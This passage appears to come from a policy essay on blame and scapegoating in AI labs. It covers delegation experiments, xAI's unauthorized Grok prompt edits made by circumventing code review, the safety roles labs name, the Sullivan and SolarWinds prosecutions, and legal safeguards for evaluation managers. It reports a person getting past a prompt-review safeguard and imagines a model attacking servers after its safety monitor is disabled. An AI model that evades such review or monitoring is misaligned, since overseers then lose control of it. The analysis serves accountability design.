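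Making a choice seems to attract blame, even when the choice cannot make the result fair. The head of evaluations in the hospital case was in an uncomfortably similar position. The head of product ordered her to fit the tests into one week, but she presumably decided which exercises to include. After the attack, leaving out the long exercises could look like her decision.

*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) also found that acting through an intermediary can reduce a person's punishment. A player could keep $10 that might have gone to a poorer player, or sell an intermediary the right to split it. At a price of $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share, so the poorer player got nothing either way. Observers took $5.22 from the player who kept the money directly and $4.30 from the one who used the intermediary. They could not punish the intermediary, so the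 experiment shows only that the first player benefited. In a variant that involved taking money from the poorer player, using an intermediary made no clear difference.

Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, objects that these games may not measure blame, since people can dislike an unequal split of money without thinking that anyone did wrong. He asked people about blame directly, using written scenarios in which legislators left a decision to a government agency. Participants blamed the legislators significantly less when the agency made the decision, even if the agency could not change the outcome.

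Using someone else to avoid blame does not always work. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson announced the decider's choice but had no part in making it. Recipients then punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair split, apparently because of how the spokespeople delivered the news.

These findings all come from experiments with small stakes, and in the punishment games people knew exactly who had chosen what. The public seldom knows who chose what at an AI lab, which probably makes it easier to shift the blame onto whoever the lab names. The juries that acquitted Forkner, Kaluza and the three rail employees could convict only if they were sure beyond reasonable doubt, and defence lawyers had plenty of time to ask them why nobody more senior was on trial. The experiments are therefore a better guide to who gets fired or criticised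 in the newspapers than to who gets convicted.

### xAI's unnamed employees

In 2025, the AI company xAI twice blamed someone it did not name for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before it answers a user.

In February users discovered that the prompt included an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the instruction.

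In May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, breaking its internal policies and circumventing its code review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock.

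Somebody at xAI probably did take a safety shortcut in May by getting round a required review. The company has not said who it was, what job they held, how they got past the review, or whether they had the authority to waive it. The statement would fit either a junior engineer who exploited a loophole or a senior one with permission to override the system. It isn't clear that the employee in the February incident broke a rule at all. Babuschkin did not say that xAI required a second person to approve prompt changes. If it didn't, whoever was in charge of the process had left one person free to rewrite the chatbot's instructions for millions of users.

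Together, the two statements make a stronger case against xAI's managers than either does alone. After February the managers knew that one employee could add a bad instruction to a public product, and in May it happened again. A regulator applying a reasonable-steps standard would want to know what they had changed in those three months. If the standard were knowledge instead, the same facts would mostly implicate the person who made the edit.

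The two employees have been blamed publicly, but no court or regulator has found that either did anything unlawful, and nobody outside the company has heard their side. Unlike defendants, they had no chance to question the evidence or call a witness. They were not named, which spared them the worst of the publicity, but colleagues could presumably work out who had recently arrived from OpenAI.

xAI didn't always point to a person. When Grok praised Hitler in July, the company blamed an update to code that fed into the chatbot. Somebody must have written and approved that update as well, so whether an incident has a human culprit can depend on how the company chooses to describe it.

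### Junior people who were at fault

Concern about scapegoats can go too far. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island helped cause the accident and made it worse. Harding put on too few handbrakes, and putting on enough is one of the most basic parts of a train driver's job. The engineer at General Motors realised the switch was faulty and corrected it without filing the required paperwork, which made it much harder to connect the old switches with the crashes. His managers ran a company that was bad at sharing information, but they did not make him hide the correction.

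Rank is a poor guide to who decided. Suppose a junior engineer at a lab switches off a safety monitor for the weekend because it slows down her experiment. She knows the rule and has an easy alternative, and she doesn't tell anyone, including her manager. If the model attacks another company's servers that Sunday, the manager may have done everything a competent manager would do. The engineer took the shortcut, but a law that exempted all junior staff would not hold her liable.

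The engineer is in a very different position if her manager told her that the experiment had to finish by Monday and that he didn't want to hear about the monitor. She still switched it off, and she could have refused or complained, but a fair investigator would spend more time on him than on her. Blame depends on how much choice each of them had and what each knew.

Vasquez's only task was to watch the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment for failing to do it properly. If Uber's managers did as much as she did to cause the crash by taking the second person out of the car, she was also a scapegoat. No criminal court has considered whether they did, because prosecutors never charged any of them.

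## Whether naming a responsible person in advance prevents scapegoating

After an accident, almost everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. Legislators could try to prevent this by requiring each lab to name the person responsible for a safety measure before anything goes wrong, as British banks must do for their senior managers.

Supporters argue that a lab that names a responsible person in January doesn't know which test somebody will skip in May, so it can't pick a culprit to suit the facts. xAI could more easily blame employees it never identified because nobody outside the company knew who had to approve changes to Grok's prompt. Naming someone in advance also gives her fair warning. She can turn the post down, or she can ask for enough authority to do it properly and keep records from her first day.

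Critics reply that the lab chooses whom to name, so it can pick someone it is willing to lose. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed drug company executives for a 1984 book, and some told him that their companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". These companies arranged their lines of responsibility to end at this person, then moved him to a safer job after some years of loyal service. American drug companies had a particular reason to do this, because courts could convict their officers without proof of personal fault.

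A lab might not have to pay much for a willing scapegoat. Suppose a manager earning $400,000 faces a one-in-five chance of being fined 15 per cent of her pay, or $60,000. An extra $12,000 would cover that risk. If the fine would also end her career, which she values at $5 million, she would want about $1 million. A lab that stood to gain $50 million from an early launch could easily pay that.

Naming someone in advance settles who will get the blame, but the blame is fair only if that person could have prevented the shortcut.

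### Who holds named safety roles now

To prevent a shortcut, a person usually needs the power to stop a release, money for tests, and a way to reach the board when the chief executive disagrees. The labs' documents and the European Union's code of practice differ on all three.

| Role | Can it stop a release? | Does it have a budget? | Does it reach the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently, but no rule covers a disagreement with the chief executive | Oversees resources, with no stated budget of its own | Yes, usually after the decision |
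| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it only recommends | No, the leadership provides resources | No stated right to go to the board |
| Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitoring executive under the EU code | Not stated | Must have appropriate resources | Not stated, though a board committee or similar body oversees the process |

Anthropic's officer comes closest to having real power. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, and the officer and the chief executive together decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board and a separate trust normally learn of those decisions afterwards. They must approve a risk report only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks from other labs' models.

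The officer can be any "designated member of staff". In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, according to AI Productivity. A founder can argue with a chief executive on fairly equal terms, but the policy would also allow Anthropic to appoint someone much easier to overrule.

OpenAI separates the safety role from the power to decide. Its *Preparedness Framework* gives every final decision to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The leadership also appoints the members of the safety advisory group for one year at a time and can decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework did not identify the members. A board committee, which Zico Kolter chairs according to the OpenAI Foundation, can review the leadership's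 decisions, and the board can reverse them.

This arrangement is bad for safety if the leadership ignores good advice, but it protects quite well against scapegoating. OpenAI could hardly blame an adviser for a release when its own rules give that decision to the chief executive. The main danger is that the chief executive could delegate the decision to someone else.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal duties in California and Europe, is less helpful because its section on "allocation of responsibility" assigns nothing to a named person or post. The section makes two OpenAI companies responsible for compliance and gives the board of the Irish one a duty of oversight. Elsewhere, the framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. In August OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and moved its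 duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Alex Goryachev, relaying a *Financial Times* report, writes that senior staff in separate teams now carry out the biosecurity and cybersecurity evaluations. They may do the work just as well, but outsiders can less easily tell who would be held responsible if a test were missed.

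Google DeepMind has become vaguer about who approves what. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the company's safety framework, which named three councils that might approve the response to a dangerous ability. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), allows the general release of a model that reaches a danger threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Its governance section states that responsibilities are "clearly defined" but doesn't list them. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin.

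The EU's code of practice is more demanding about assigning responsibility. Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires labs that sign the code to define responsibility for the most serious risks at every level of the organisation. A lab is presumed to comply if, among other things, it makes the executives who run research or products responsible for the risks of that work. A different executive, who runs neither, must monitor them. The lab must give the people with these duties suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

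Making the head of product responsible for the risk, even though he is the one who wants to launch, stops a lab from leaving the risk with a safety officer while he answers only for the launch date. In the hospital case, he would have been responsible for the danger as well as the deadline, and someone without a deadline would have been watching him.

The code has three weaknesses as a protection for junior staff. Executives can pass duties down to operational managers, and Commitment 8 doesn't state how much responsibility the executives then keep. The code also gives no individual a veto. And labs need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, so the fullest list of responsibilities may be visible only to regulators.

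### Joe Sullivan and Timothy Brown

The closest existing job is chief information security officer, the person in charge of protecting a company's computers and data. These officers hold a named post and often warn about weaknesses that only other people can pay to fix. American authorities have taken two well-known officers to court.

Joe Sullivan became Uber's security chief in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating an earlier theft of drivers' data. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), he testified in that investigation and supervised some of Uber's official answers. In October 2016 hackers used much the same method as in the earlier theft to download the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and some colleagues paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign an agreement that presented the theft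 as authorised research.

Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell the general counsel. He also approved new statements telling the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

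A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, by the blogger Dissent (2025), reports that he received three years' probation. The appeals court upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, according to the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026).

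The jury convicted Sullivan for what he did after the breach, not for his job title, though many security chiefs saw the prosecution as a warning that they could go to prison for being hacked. Sullivan had plenty of power over how he responded. He could have told the FTC or the general counsel, and he could have refused to approve the statements.

The treatment of Uber and Kalanick gives more reason to fear scapegoating. Uber avoided prosecution by admitting that its staff had failed to report the breach and agreeing to cooperate in the case against Sullivan. Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick, and the sentencing judge asked why. Kalanick may have known much less than Sullivan did, and no court has found him at fault.

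On appeal, Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The court didn't decide whether he did, because Uber had a duty and he had caused it to stay silent. On the same reasoning, an AI lab's safety officer who hid an incident from a federal investigation could be guilty even if only the lab had to disclose it.

Timothy Brown had less power. He ran the security group at the software company SolarWinds and reported to the chief information officer. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software, and as many as 18,000 customers had installed it by the time the attack was discovered in December 2020. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about its security. It was the SEC's first such case against a security chief.

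The case depended mostly on a statement on the company's website describing strong passwords and careful control of access. The SEC compared it with internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which Brown warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the claim about the website statement continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

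Brown could warn his superiors, but he presumably could not set the company's security budget. He did have some control over what the company told customers about its security, which was the subject of the surviving claim. No court decided whether he had misled anyone, but he spent two years as a defendant, and the SEC used his warning as evidence against him.

The security company BlackFog surveyed 400 people who make security decisions for British and American companies in 2024. Seventy per cent said stories of security chiefs being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job. About 41 per cent said the trend had made their board take security more seriously, but only 10 per cent said it had brought in more money. BlackFog sells security products, and its survey asked about opinions, so it can't show whether good people left. The gap between attention and money is still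 worrying, because a lab might also make its safety chief more nervous without paying for more tests.

The comparison with AI labs is closest for cover-ups, because a lab's safety chief who hid an incident would be in much the same position as Sullivan. It is weaker for safety shortcuts. A security chief mainly defends the company against outsiders, whereas a safety chief may have to delay the company's most valuable product. The chief executive therefore has more reason to overrule and to blame a safety chief than a security chief.

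### An evaluation manager and her chief executive

In a hypothetical case, a lab names the manager of its evaluation team, who is three levels below the chief executive, as the person responsible for safety testing. Ten days before a launch, she writes to the chief executive that her team has not finished the promised tests of whether the model can break into computer networks, and she asks for a three-week delay. He replies that the launch will go ahead. Criminals later use the model to shut down a water company. When the regulator asks the lab who was responsible for testing, the lab gives her name.

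| Rule | Evaluation manager | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge standard | Liable, unless the law excuses people who gave a warning | Liable, because her message told him |
| Reasonable-steps standard | Probably not liable | Liable, unless he had a good reason |
| Liability by position | Not liable if he could overrule her | Liable |
| Liability for the firm alone | Not liable | Not liable |

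So the manager would often win in court. But she could lose her job and reputation long before a court heard the case. Under a pure knowledge standard, her own warning would also be the best evidence against her. Legislators can protect her in several ways, each meant to stop a different evasion.

### Safeguards against a chosen scapegoat

Setting a minimum rank for the responsible person stops a lab from naming someone junior. Most of the employees in Garrett's study of corporate prosecutions were middle managers, roughly the evaluation manager's rank. If the law required the responsible person to report directly to the chief executive, the lab could not have named her. However, the lab could call her "vice-president for evaluations" and have her report to the chief executive without giving her any more power. The law should therefore define rank by what the holder can do, such as delay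 a release, spend a testing budget, and speak to the board without asking permission.

**Regulator approval.** A lab could still pick somebody senior who is incompetent or never argues. A regulator can interview the candidate and the chief executive separately and ask each what happens when they disagree. If their answers differ, the regulator should refuse approval until the lab has settled the matter in writing. The regulator would soon have learned that the evaluation manager couldn't delay anything. But the regulator checks the post only on the day it gives approval. If the lab later cut the manager's team from twelve people to five, she could be responsible for tests she no longer had the staff to run. The post holder should confirm every year that they still have the necessary powers and resources, and the lab should report any large change at once.

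**Written responsibilities should have no gaps.** The lab made the manager responsible for "testing", but launching before the tests were finished was a separate decision that was on nobody's list. A lab that wanted to protect its executives would leave out that kind of decision. Lists of topics make this easy, because the launch can seem to fall under both "testing" and "product", or under neither. A list of decisions works better, because it would state who may shorten a test, who may release a model with tests unfinished, and who may restart work after an incident. The lab would also have to update the list when the organisation changed. OpenAI, for instance, would have recorded who took over each of the Preparedness team's duties in August.

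A chief executive who hands a duty to a subordinate may later say that he trusted her. Under a rule that keeps responsibility with the delegator, much like the one for British bank managers, he is still responsible for how he chose, funded and supervised her. The rule matters less if he overruled her, because the launch was then his own decision. It matters much more if he never replied to her message, or if he had cut her budget in March and left her to decide which tests to drop.

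Some labs might prefer to name nobody, or to leave the post empty for a year. If the law makes the chief executive responsible whenever the post is vacant, he has a strong reason to fill it. This default is more useful if the law also treats an invalid appointment as a vacancy. The manager was below the minimum rank, so her appointment would be invalid and the chief executive would have been responsible all along. The regulator would not have to prove that the lab meant to make her a scapegoat. A grace period of perhaps 30 days would be fair when someone resigns suddenly.

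A defence based on recorded objections would protect the manager from a lab that ignores her advice and then blames her for the result. She would have this defence if she told someone with the power to stop the launch what was missing and why it mattered, early enough for that person to act. The law needs to state this clearly because, as Brown's experience shows, a written warning otherwise mainly proves that its writer knew of the danger.

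The defence needs limits. If the manager later signed a statement that the tests were complete, she should lose the defence, because she would have helped to deceive whoever relied on that statement. It also shouldn't protect a person who could have stopped the launch on their own. And if objecting has no downside, cautious staff may object to every release, until nobody can pick out the serious warnings. Requiring each objection to name a missing test and the delay it needs would discourage most of these routine objections.

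It is harder to say whether she should also have gone to the board. Anthropic promises that at least one board member will receive any staff report of a possible breach of its policy by the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's governance section has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive, who is most likely to overrule the officer. It is reasonable to expect a named officer to use a safe route to the board if the lab guarantees one, but without that guarantee, a manager who has watched colleagues lose their jobs shouldn't have to risk her own to keep her defence.

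The chief executive must still be able to overrule her, because evaluators are sometimes wrong and an outside team might already have run the same tests. But he should have to write down his reasons, and the record should show that the decision was his.

**Separate lawyers for employees.** After the attack, the lab's lawyers will want to interview the manager. They act for the lab, which can give her answers to prosecutors in return for lenient treatment. Her own lawyer could warn her of this and make sure investigators see the chief executive's reply. She may not be able to afford one, and the lab can pressure her by refusing to pay.

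The accounting firm KPMG similarly limited and then cut off payment of legal fees for former staff accused of selling illegal tax shelters. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because prosecutors had pushed the firm into doing so, and an appeals court agreed the following year. That ruling would not help the manager if the lab cut her off without government pressure. Legislators could require labs to set the money aside when they name someone, and to pay it even if they later dismiss her.

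### When nobody objects

Together, these rules would put most of the blame for the water company attack on the chief executive. Her objection and his reply would both be on file, and the minimum rank and the default would have made him the responsible person from the start.

A more careful chief executive would avoid overruling anyone. He could appoint a well-qualified officer who dislikes conflict, praise teams that launch on time, and make it known that delays disappoint him. The officer would then approve the launch without objecting, and the file would show that a properly appointed person had decided freely. She would deserve some of the blame because she could have refused, but she would receive nearly all of it, even though he had done much to bring about the decision.

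A regulator could look for this by counting objections. If a competent officer would object to about one release in ten, the chance of no objections in 20 releases is 0.9^20, or roughly 12 per cent. Finding no objections would be a good reason to interview the officer and her predecessors about how the chief executive treats bad news, but far too weak to prove anything against him.
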